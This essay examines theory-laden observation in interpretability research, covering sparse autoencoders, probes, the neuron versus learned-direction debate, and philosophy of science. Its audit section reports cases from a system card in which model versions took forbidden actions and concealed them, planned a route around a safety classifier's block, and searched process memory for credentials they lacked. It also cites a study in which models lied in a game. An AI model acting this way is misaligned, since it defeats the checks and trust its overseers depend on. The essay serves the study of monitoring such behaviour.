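# Theory-laden observation in interpretability findings about model internals

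## What interpretability researchers look at, and how they report it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers create a language model through a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, rather than by writing its behaviour by hand, so they mostly do not know how the finished model answers questions or writes programs. Interpretability researchers record the numbers a model computes while it runs and try to work out what those numbers represent.

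AI companies now use interpretability methods to examine the models they sell, both before release and after a model has misbehaved, because a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what drove its behavior. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of plans from Anthropic, that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

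Interpretability researchers report their results in ordinary sentences, such as "this model has a feature for deception" or "that model represents a certain goal." Each result depends on earlier choices about where to look, what units to use, which instrument to use and what to name the things found. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when its content, selection or reliability depends on theoretical assumptions. Findings about model internals are theory-laden in a fairly literal way, since many of the assumptions are written into the researchers' code, where anyone with access can change them and run the study again.

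### From activations to features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. In a toy network whose activations have only three, the activation for the word "bank" might be (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), and a person couldn't interpret those numbers just by looking at them.

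In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the layers share one running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result to it instead of overwriting it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. If the toy activation is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and the next layer adds (0.1, 0.4, 0), the layer after that receives (0.3, −0.6, 0.5).

Some of these additions come from neurons, which *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines as the hidden units of a network's MLP layers. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simplest kind of network block. A neuron outputs a single number, multiplies one fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as a small push that always has the same direction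 but varies in size with the context.

To read an activation, a researcher has to choose a set of directions, called a basis, in which to express it. A direction is also a list of numbers, and the researcher gets the reading along it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, applying the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the activation (0.3, −0.6, 0.5) gives 0.18 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.58. A feature is a concept or variable that the model itself is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, ties a linear feature to a direction in the residual stream and distinguishes features from components, the places where computation happens. The claim that a given direction carries a given feature is a hypothesis about the model, and calculating a reading along that direction does not by itself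 show that the hypothesis is true.

Researchers began by studying neurons, but found that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the informal research essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, which Cammarata now disputes, is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

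Superposition could, for example, represent three features with only two numbers. The features would point 120 degrees apart in a plane, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and reading it along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative readings recovers the right answer. If the first two are both present at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. If all three are present at that strength, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme works as long as few features are present at a time, which is why superposition goes together with the assumption that features are sparse.

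### The instruments

If superposition holds, researchers cannot match individual features to individual neurons, and they need a tool that can find more directions than an activation has entries. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while using few directions. An SAE might rewrite the activation at the word "Paris" as 3.1 times entry 812 plus 1.4 times entry 20,455, with every other entry at zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Dictionaries for large models have since reached millions of entries.

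Each entry is a latent. Many papers call it a "feature", but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field by some thirty researchers, notes that "latent" has come into use because "feature" already means several things. A latent is a product of the method, and it may match a feature of the model, part of one, or nothing the model uses.

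Probing instead starts with a concept the researcher already has. The researcher collects examples with and without it, say a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, records the activations, and trains a classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe class is the family of functions the classifier may use, such as linear functions or small neural networks. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe detects correlations. If the false statements happened to be longer, a probe for truth could succeed by detecting length.

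Neurons and latents have no built-in names, so a person or a language model has to label them, usually by gathering the inputs on which the unit is most active and writing down what they share. The label can miss what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. A newer method works without a dictionary of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model, called an activation verbalizer, to describe an activation in a passage of text, and a second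 copy to rebuild the activation from that passage.

The methods described so far only observe the model. In an intervention, the researcher removes, replaces or adds to an activation and looks at what the model then does. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". The researcher copies in activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and sees whether the answer shifts from Paris to Rome. Activations that shift the answer carry information about which country the prompt names. The test can't detect information the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

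### A report of a hidden goal

Suppose an auditor is examining a language model before its release. The auditor asks the model whether developers should be able to shut it down and whether it would accept closer monitoring, and it answers cooperatively. But while the model writes these answers, a latent labelled "concealing intentions" activates, and the auditor reports that the model has a hidden goal.

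The case is invented, but real audits come close to it. In April 2026 Anthropic published the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, the technical and safety document accompanying the release of that model. Earlier versions of the model had, on rare occasions, taken forbidden actions and then concealed them. Latents with names such as "strategic manipulation" were active at the time, and the system card concludes that these versions were "aware their actions were deceptive". That claim about awareness accompanied visible misconduct, while the imaginary auditor makes a stronger claim with neither misconduct nor a suspicious answer as evidence.

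Getting from the activations to the hidden goal takes five steps.

1. The auditor chooses a place and a basis: this layer, these tokens, learned directions or neurons. Anthropic's team read a middle layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, in a snapshot from the later part of training. It ran its analyses on a variety of early versions of the model, so the version under study need not have been the one that supplied the dictionary.

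2. The auditor fits a dictionary or a probe. The training data already matter here. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. A latent for concealment can fire only if the dictionary contains one.

3. The auditor attaches a label. This can mean reading a latent's strongest examples and naming what they share, or starting with the name and searching for a latent to fit. Anthropic did the latter for most of its monitoring. It drew up a list of concepts in advance, deception among them, generated pairs of texts that differed in the concept, and picked out the latents that corresponded.

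4. The auditor sets a threshold for "active". Anthropic took each latent's highest value in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value lay in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

5. The auditor infers a goal from the active, labelled latent.

The fourth step determines how often there is anything to report. By definition, about one calibration transcript in a hundred lies above the 99th percentile, so each latent will flag roughly one ordinary transcript in a hundred even if the model is concealing nothing. An auditor who watched fifty latents that varied independently would get at least one flag on about 40 percent of ordinary transcripts (fewer in practice, since latents for related concepts tend to fire together). Anthropic therefore filtered its flags. An automated pipeline grouped the transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept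 or writing fiction about it, and people then reviewed the most worrying of the rest. The imaginary auditor has not done this filtering and needs to, because a question about whether an AI would deceive its overseers is about concealment and can trigger a flag even when the model is concealing nothing.

The fifth step is the longest, and an episode in the system card shows how much room it leaves for interpretation. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a way around it. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired, although the text mentioned neither. The activation verbalizer produced descriptions in which the workaround was legitimate. In its detailed analysis, Anthropic interprets the latents as tracking the circumvention of a check, not as evidence that the model thinks circumvention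 is wrong. The phrase about awareness of deception comes from a summary elsewhere in the card, which groups what appears to be the same episode with two others. The two statements are strictly compatible, but they would leave most readers with different pictures of the model, even though both are based on the same latents.

A latent can also fail to fire when its label applies. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game in which lying about one's faction helps a player win. All 38 language models in the study lied. The researchers then examined Gemma and Llama models with existing SAEs, and found that latents automatically labeled as related to deception seldom fired during the lies. Turning those latents up or down did not stop the lying. If a "deception" latent can fail to fire during a deliberate lie, its firing is weaker evidence of lying than the label suggests.

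An intervention could help the auditor, but its result also needs interpreting. In another Mythos Preview episode, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them in the memory of a running process. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less often because it often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. When they suppressed the latent, the model also searched less often, this time because it did not consider doing so and went about the task by ordinary means. The latent plainly has effects, but anyone who had read the label as "urge to write unsafe code" would have predicted the first result wrongly. Anthropic interprets the latent as carrying both the idea of the risky action and a negative attitude towards it.

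Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of research into decomposing the network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. They say the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. The auditor's five steps include decomposing and describing but not validating.

### Exact numbers, uncertain meaning

None of this casts doubt on the measurements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that interpretability is unusual among the sciences because its observations are exact and its experiments perfectly reproducible. Two auditors who run the same text through the same weights will record the same activation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If they share an SAE and a threshold, they will also agree on whether the latent fired. A third auditor with a different SAE may get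 different values, but those will be just as exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat features, however, as unseen entities that researchers must posit, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. The dispute over the auditor's report is about how to interpret the measurements.

Researchers can test how much a report would change if they did a step differently, for example with another layer, a larger dictionary or a fresh set of labels. Anthropic built a probe for whether Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested and compared it with the activation verbalizer's descriptions. The two were only weakly correlated, although both were meant to detect the same thing. Automated systems have begun to run such comparisons routinely. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a stage that checks whether a conclusion holds when the method, dataset or model changes.

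The report's support for the claim about a goal may also depend on what the auditor already believed. An auditor who suspects a hidden goal will ask about oversight, put concealment on the list of concepts, and see concealment in a latent's strongest examples where a colleague might see diplomacy or office politics. The suspicion may therefore have influenced the choice of questions, latent and name before the latent fires. Repeating the measurement would not reveal this influence, because the same choices would give the same numbers.

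## What it means to say that an observation is theory-laden

In a debate that predates neural networks, philosophers of science used "theory-laden" for several different claims about how prior belief affects observation. Not all of these claims give reason to doubt the auditor's report about a hidden goal.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists cannot set theory aside while they experiment, because nobody can adjust an instrument or interpret its reading without theory. The physiologist Claude Bernard had told experimenters to set theory aside until the facts were in. Duhem thought this rule was hard to follow in physiology but at least clear there, since someone who cuts a nerve root to see whether a limb stops moving can describe the limb without mentioning the theory of nerves. Hanson (1965), in *Patterns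 of Discovery*, quotes one of Duhem's illustrations from physics. A visitor to a laboratory sees an iron bar swinging and a spot of light moving along a scale. The physicist, when asked what he is doing, says that he is measuring the electrical resistance of some spools of wire.

Duhem concluded that a failed prediction shows that something in a theory is wrong, but not which part. Newton's theory of light as a stream of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault found that it travels more slowly. The error could have been in the projectiles themselves or in the forces that Newton's followers supposed to act on them. A negative result in interpretability is ambiguous in the same way. *The Secret Agenda* reports that turning "deception" latents up and down did not stop a model from lying. The labels may have been wrong, the model may have been using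 other directions to lie, or the adjustments may have been too weak.

Hanson, whose book first appeared in 1958, imagined two astronomers watching the dawn. Tycho Brahe believed that the sun goes round the earth, and Johannes Kepler believed that the earth goes round the sun. The same light reaches both men's eyes, and they could draw identical sketches. Hanson accepted that they see the same thing in one sense, but argued that in another sense Tycho sees the sun setting out on its daily journey while Kepler sees the horizon turning away from a fixed sun. He denied that each man first takes in a neutral picture and then interprets it. People looking at a drawing that flips between an old woman and a young one do not notice a separate step of interpretation.

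In another of his examples, which is closer to interpretability, two microbiologists look at a clot in a stained cell. One sees an organ of the cell, a Golgi body, and the other sees a blemish left by bad staining. The first asks why anyone should distrust this stain when biologists accept organs found by the same general method. The answer depends on the theory of the microscope and the stain, so looking harder at the slide won't settle the disagreement. A researcher who wonders whether a latent belongs to the model or only to the SAE is in much the same position.

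Kuhn (1962), in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, extended the idea to whole communities. He argued that scientists in one field share a paradigm, a body of theory, methods and standard examples. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times in places where Uranus must have been. One of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noticing that it moved. William Herschel, with a better telescope, noticed that it had a visible disk and announced a new comet. Another astronomer, Lexell, suggested months later that it was a planet. Kuhn thought this change in how astronomers saw the object probably helped them find twenty asteroids by 1850 with ordinary instruments, though he called the evidence equivocal. He was also cautious about applying experiments on perception to science, because the experimenter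 knows which playing card the subject really saw, and a scientist has nobody with that kind of knowledge to consult.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), Paul Feyerabend joined Hanson and Kuhn in arguing that scientists can't use evidence to test a theory without committing themselves to that theory. He also proposed a thought experiment in which equipment registers the quantity of interest without any human perceiving it. Scientists could test a theory just as well against the equipment's output. Interpretability comes close to this situation, since software records every activation and a person may see only a summary.

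### Four claims under one name

These writers made at least four different claims, which can be true or false separately.

One meaning is that theory shapes perception, so that people with different expectations have different experiences. In the early twentieth century, Rutherford's and Pettersson's laboratories looked for faint flashes on a screen that would show elements breaking up under bombardment. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from elements for which Rutherford's saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, switched between normal conditions and ones in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it only plausible that expectation was the cause.

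Another claim is that the meaning of observation words depends on theory. Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test a gas by mixing it with nitric oxide over water and watching the water level. Priestley took the change in level to measure phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. Lavoisier later took it to measure oxygen. Their descriptions conflicted, yet they reported the same water levels.

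Theory also determines what people record. Kuhn's example is a stone swinging on a string. An Aristotelian, who thinks the stone is falling with difficulty, would measure its weight, the height to which someone had raised it and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo, who saw a pendulum, would measure the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a thought experiment because no Aristotelian pendulum records exist. If they did, a later reader couldn't work out the time per swing from them, however honest the entries were.

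The last claim, which comes from Duhem, is that interpreting an instrument's readings requires theory. Functional brain imaging, for example, relies on a long chain of assumptions. A scanner makes protons in the blood give off radio signals, which fade at a rate that depends on how much oxygen the blood carries. Software estimates oxygen levels from these signals. Researchers then assume that blood just downstream of active neurons carries more oxygen, and color the picture accordingly. If that assumption were false, the colors would still record something about blood but would not show which neurons were active.

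The remedies differ too. Chadwick's trick works against expectation and does nothing about a bad theory of blood flow.

### Can belief change what people see?

The best-known attack on the idea that observation is theory-laden, Fodor's *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), relies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outward. The usual explanation is that the visual system treats the two figures as corners at different distances and corrects their apparent size, so perception does draw on assumptions about the world. But people who know that the lines are equal still see them as unequal.

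Fodor concluded that perception is "encapsulated", meaning that it makes inferences from a small, fixed stock of assumptions and has no access to most of what the perceiver believes. To show that a scientist's theories change what the scientist sees, an opponent would need to show that perception has access to those theories, and the illusion suggests that it mostly doesn't. People do use everything they know when they form beliefs, so nobody who knows the illusion believes that one line is longer. On this view, two scientists with rival theories can watch the same dial, see the same thing, and find out that one of them predicted wrongly.

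Fodor also denied that the surrounding theory fixes the whole meaning of a word like "white", which he thought may mean what it does because of its connection with white things. But he accepted the claim about instruments. He agreed that when scientists talk of observing reaction times, they assume the theory of the clock, and that what they can observe changes as such theories improve.

Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, gave two replies about perception. First, even if everyone's vision contains the same unchangeable assumptions, those assumptions may still be false, and people would agree only because they shared a bias. Second, he argued that perception is much less rigid than the illusion suggests. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt within about a week of ordinary activity, and they are briefly disoriented again after taking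 the lenses off. He added that nobody had ever claimed that merely adopting a belief changes what a scientist sees. The change takes long practice, as it does for a musician who learns to hear chords.

Churchland described an imaginary community whose members believe that heat is a fluid called caloric. When they touch a hot kettle, they judge that its caloric pressure is high, just as directly as we judge that it is hot. There is no such fluid, even though their nerves work like anyone else's and they all agree.

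Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, answered that a growing body must keep readjusting its hand-eye coordination, so adaptation to the lenses is the flexibility one would expect. Churchland needed a case in which learning physics changed how things look, and Fodor thought he had none. Vision's built-in assumptions concern such things as how solid objects project onto the retina, and they leave perception neutral on almost every question that scientists use observation to settle. Fodor did describe attention as a "wild card", because scientists must also agree on which part of an experiment to look at, so his reply leaves the claim about selection largely unchallenged.

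Fodor seems to have the stronger argument about dial readings, since Priestley and Lavoisier did agree about the water. But as Churchland points out, agreement can come from a shared assumption. This point doesn't depend on how vision works, and it applies to any instrument that many people use.

### Data and phenomena

In 1988, Jim Bogen and James Woodward moved the discussion away from the senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguished data, the individual records that an investigation produces, from phenomena, the regular and repeatable facts that scientists infer from them. The fact that lead melts at about 327.5 °C is a phenomenon. Individual thermometer readings are data, and no theory of metals predicts them, because too many unrelated causes affect them. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerves, his data depended on the position of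 the electrodes, the slow decay of the nerve, and the vibrations when his teacher A. V. Hill walked heavily up and down the stairs.

To get from data to a phenomenon, scientists must decide which features of the records to keep, correct or ignore. The claims about instruments and selection apply to these decisions. Robert Millikan, measuring the charge of the electron with oil drops, wrote "Publish" beside one drop's data in April 1912. He then calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other results, wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out without explanation. Perception and meaning matter little in such decisions. Millikan could read his own figures, and people who disagree about a blip on a Geiger counter mostly disagree about what caused it, not about what their words mean.

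The distinction between data and phenomena applies to the auditor's case. The value of one latent at one token is a datum, while the claim "This model tends to conceal its aims when asked about oversight" describes a phenomenon, if it is true. Footsteps on the stairs don't disturb the auditor's reading, but the inference from datum to phenomenon is no shorter. The reading may still change with the wording of the question, the token, the layer or the dictionary, and the auditor has to decide which of these changes matter.

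### What an SAE takes for granted

The claim about instruments is the one that applies most obviously to interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an SAE is not free of human theory, even though nobody tells it which concepts to find. They cite work by Locatello and colleagues showing that no method can, in general, separate data into its underlying factors without assuming something about their structure. Anyone who uses an SAE assumes that the model's features are linear and sparse.

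Both assumptions could be false for a given model. Suppose a model stored the day of the week as a position on a circle. An SAE would still describe it as a sum of separate directions, perhaps one for each day, and that list would not show that Sunday lies next to Monday.

The choice of SAE architecture adds a further assumption. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero whenever its value falls below a threshold. Suppose four latents have the values 3.1, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.2. A TopK SAE that keeps two will drop the last two, and so will a JumpReLU SAE with its thresholds at 0.5. Dropping them does little harm if features are not usually both weakly active and important, a conjecture Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. But if the latent at 0.3 carried a signal that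 decided whether the model refused a request, the researcher would miss it.

More evidence can't outweigh these assumptions as it could a researcher's hunch. Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025), in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, model a scientist's theory as a limit on which hypotheses are admissible at all. They argue that philosophers shouldn't equate a theory with a prior, a starting estimate of how probable each hypothesis is. An SAE's architecture also limits which hypotheses are admissible. More training data will improve the dictionary, but no amount of it will make a standard SAE report a circle as a circle.

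Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that researchers choose such assumptions either because they have reason to think them true of the data or because the results will be easier for people to understand. Only the first reason supports a claim about the model. A readable dictionary is more useful than an unreadable one, but the model may compute in ways that people find hard to read.

A trained SAE fits Fodor's description of sealed-off perception better than the human eye does, because its readings don't change when the researcher becomes suspicious or learns that one of the SAE's assumptions is false. Churchland's objection therefore applies in full. Auditors who share an SAE agree about its readings, just as the caloric people agree about the kettle, but their agreement is no evidence for the assumptions built into the SAE.

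### Perception, meaning and selection in interpretability

Theory is unlikely to shape perception much while a computer is storing activations. It is more likely to do so later, when someone reads a latent's strongest examples and sees what they have in common. The debate about vision is only partly relevant here, because Fodor defended the neutrality of how things look, while an auditor who decides that twenty passages are all "about concealment" is forming a belief. Fodor himself held that forming a belief draws on everything a person knows.

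The claim about meaning applies to the words of the report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an investigator who looks at a feverish patient and may report red spots, measles symptoms or measles, depending on the rules for applying each term. An auditor could likewise report that latent 4,071 passed its threshold, that the model was processing something related to concealment, or that the model was concealing something. A colleague who doubts that models have intentions can accept the first report and reject the last. If both say "the deception latent fired", they may not notice that they disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that researchers can accept the same data and statistics and still interpret them differently because they hold different theories.

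Selection covers the auditor's questions, the tokens chosen for reading and the list of concepts prepared in advance. Interpretability has an advantage over the study of pendulums here, because anyone who still has the weights and the prompts can run the model again and record what the first researcher ignored. This helps only if someone thinks to look, and a person who shares the first researcher's list of concepts probably won't.

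### How precise an explanation has to be

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the separate claim that explanations of neural networks are value-laden as well as theory-laden. What counts as a good explanation depends on what somebody wants to do with it. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that nobody interprets a neural network as such, but only at a given scale of precision. They add that researchers must also choose how to measure precision. One researcher might check how closely an SAE rebuilds the activations, and another might check how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt activations. The same SAE could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

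A rough explanation may be enough to monitor a model or steer it. Guaranteeing that the model never conceals anything requires a much more complete one, because the concealment might be in whatever the explanation leaves out. Maximum precision is also the wrong goal, since an explanation that captured everything would include a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore compare the field with climate science and public health rather than theoretical physics, because in those fields how much evidence people demand for a result depends partly on how it will be used.

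The auditor's threshold is a small example. Lowering it from the 99th to the 95th percentile would produce five times as many flags on ordinary transcripts for each latent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to review false alarms and how much harm a missed deceptive model could do. Toxicologists face the same choice when they set a safe level of exposure to dioxins, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An auditor can properly use values to decide how many errors of each kind to tolerate, but not to decide whether the latent tracks concealment, however high the stakes.

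### Some theory, or the theory under test

Every use of evidence depends on assumptions, noticed or not, that would undermine it if they were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thermometer and notes that many philosophers no longer see this dependence as a problem. Correct assumptions do no harm, and without them a number in a notebook would not even be a temperature. Duhem drew a related distinction between experiments that apply accepted theories and experiments that test a disputed one. A person who measures a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb relies on the theory of electricity, and there is nothing illogical in that. The difficulty comes when the theory in doubt is also needed to get the result.

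So the same instrument can be harmless for one question and useless for another. An auditor might use an SAE to ask whether a model represents concealment. If the SAE's assumption that features are sparse and linear is false, the readings may be misleading, but the assumption doesn't imply that the model has a hidden goal. A researcher might use the same SAE to ask whether the model's features are sparse. Because the SAE's training rewards sparse descriptions, the researcher will tend to get one whatever the model is like.

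The auditor's suspicion can cause the same problem even if the SAE has no faults. If the suspicion guided the choices behind the reading, the reading supports it only if the same procedure could have produced evidence against it.

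## The choice of basis: neurons or learned directions

The auditor's first step was to choose a place and a basis, and the choice of basis can change how many active units there seem to be. Suppose a layer of a toy network has two neurons and both output 1 on some word. The activation is (1, 1), so someone who reads it neuron by neuron will report two active units. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, so that one points along (0.707, 0.707) and the other along (−0.707, 0.707), the readings are 1.41 and 0. The same reader would now report one active unit, although the network did the same thing.

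It takes many activations to show which axes are better, because any single vector becomes one active unit if an axis points along it. If the network only produced multiples of (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the turned axes would describe each activation with one unit, and the neurons would need two. If it only produced multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reverse would be true. This comparison assumes that a description with fewer active units is closer to the truth, which is the sparsity assumption built into SAEs.

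### Why neurons are not just another set of axes

An MLP works in three stages. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. The middle stage makes neurons special. ReLU, a simple nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the vector (1, −1) has coordinates (0, −1.41). ReLU turns these into (0, 0), which is still (0, 0) on the original axes. Rotating the neurons of a working network therefore changes its behaviour.

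The residual stream has no such stage. Other parts of the network read from it and write to it through matrices, so an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to compensate, and get a model with identical outputs. In theory, then, coordinate 17 of the residual stream means nothing in particular. (Trained models do tend to have a few unusual coordinates, perhaps because common training algorithms adjust each number separately.)

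Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call a basis privileged if the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes by applying operations that a rotation would change. The neuron basis is privileged in this sense, which gives researchers a reason to look at neurons before other directions. But the architecture only encourages this alignment, so a network could still use combinations of neurons for much of its computation.

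In many current language models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers therefore sometimes study a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and call them poles.

### How the field left neurons

In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah were studying InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, when they found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Their 2020 article *Zoom In* used this circuit (a set of connected units that do some job) to introduce superposition. InceptionV1's last layer looked even harder to interpret, with almost no neurons that anyone could understand.

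Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. Anthropic (2023) opened *Towards Monosemanticity* by arguing that the neuron is the network's most natural unit of computation but not "a natural unit for human understanding". According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the small model studied there scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, in an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

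Shone and Dunlap list three observations that turned researchers away from neurons. A single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. A model's representation of a concept appears to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons across layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, appear to involve many neurons. By the end of 2023, these observations had made learned directions the usual choice, and most tools still use them.

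### A comparison that used the wrong vector

The question reopened partly because of how researchers had compared neurons with SAEs. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, noticed that earlier studies of circuits had used the MLP's output to represent neurons. The neurons come before the MLP's second matrix and the output comes after it, so the output's coordinates are no more privileged than those of the residual stream.

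The test they used was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. After "The parents" the model should favour "are", and after "The parent" it should favour "is". Harder examples put a distracting noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers scored each unit for its influence on the choice of verb, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and set every other unit to its average value. They then measured how much of the model's preference survived:

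faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing kept) / (whole model − nothing kept)

Suppose the whole model scores "are" 4.5 points above "is". The gap is 4.3 points with the circuit alone and 0.5 points with every unit set to its average. Faithfulness is then (4.3 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.95. Completeness is the same fraction calculated with the circuit's units averaged and the rest of the model left intact. If that gap is 0.7 points, completeness is (0.7 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

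When Arora and colleagues used neuron activations instead of MLP outputs, the circuits shrank by a factor of about a hundred. Neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE latents under the usual scoring method, integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's influence by moving its activation gradually from its value on one sentence to its value on the other. The rest of the gap closed when they switched to a method called RelP, which does its scoring on a copy of the model with linear approximations in place of the nonlinear steps. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the original model. (They count the same neuron at two different words as two units.)

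On this test, neurons had seemed to need larger circuits than latents because of which vector researchers called "neurons" and how they scored influence. Neither choice looks like an assumption about neurons, and probably few readers of the earlier comparisons would have questioned them. With the wrong vector, the neuron basis was unlikely to yield the smaller circuits.

The result covers less than the paper's title might suggest. Subject-verb agreement is simple grammar, and a small circuit need not be readable, since each of 200 neurons could still be hard to describe. Arora and colleagues do give one readable case, in which Llama has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons carry the intermediate steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and changing those neurons changes the answer. Their experiment repeated an earlier study that found similar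 steps with learned directions. Finding the same intermediate step in both bases is better evidence for it than either result alone.

### One main job

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined the original evidence and concluded that the field had misread it. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. The circuit that spread a car over dog neurons produced a combination that nothing later in the network uses. Cammarata attributes the illegibility of InceptionV1's last layer to flaws in the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. With later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons become easy to interpret.

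The new account of the cat-and-car neuron, that it detects a V shape, is also a hypothesis. Unlike the old account, it implies that the neuron should respond to V shapes in pictures that contain neither a cat nor a car. If the neuron responds only to cats and cars, "V shape" is little more than a phrase that covers both. Anyone with the model and a set of pictures can test this.

Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata found a single main job in about 90% of neuron poles, though many of these also had minor offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

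This 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the two projects used different models, tools and criteria, and the 2023 project counted neurons while Cammarata's counted poles. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of neurons have one main job at each pole. Some of those neurons would have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Each would add two successes to Cammarata's count, but a project that scored whole neurons might reasonably have called it polysemantic.

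### How weak is too weak?

Cammarata says that the 90% depends on several choices, and that the cut-off for weak activations is a big one. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron's activation is 10 for the *Titanic*, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines. The same neuron then counts as responding to one subject with a cut-off of 5, two with a cut-off of 3 and three with a cut-off of 1.

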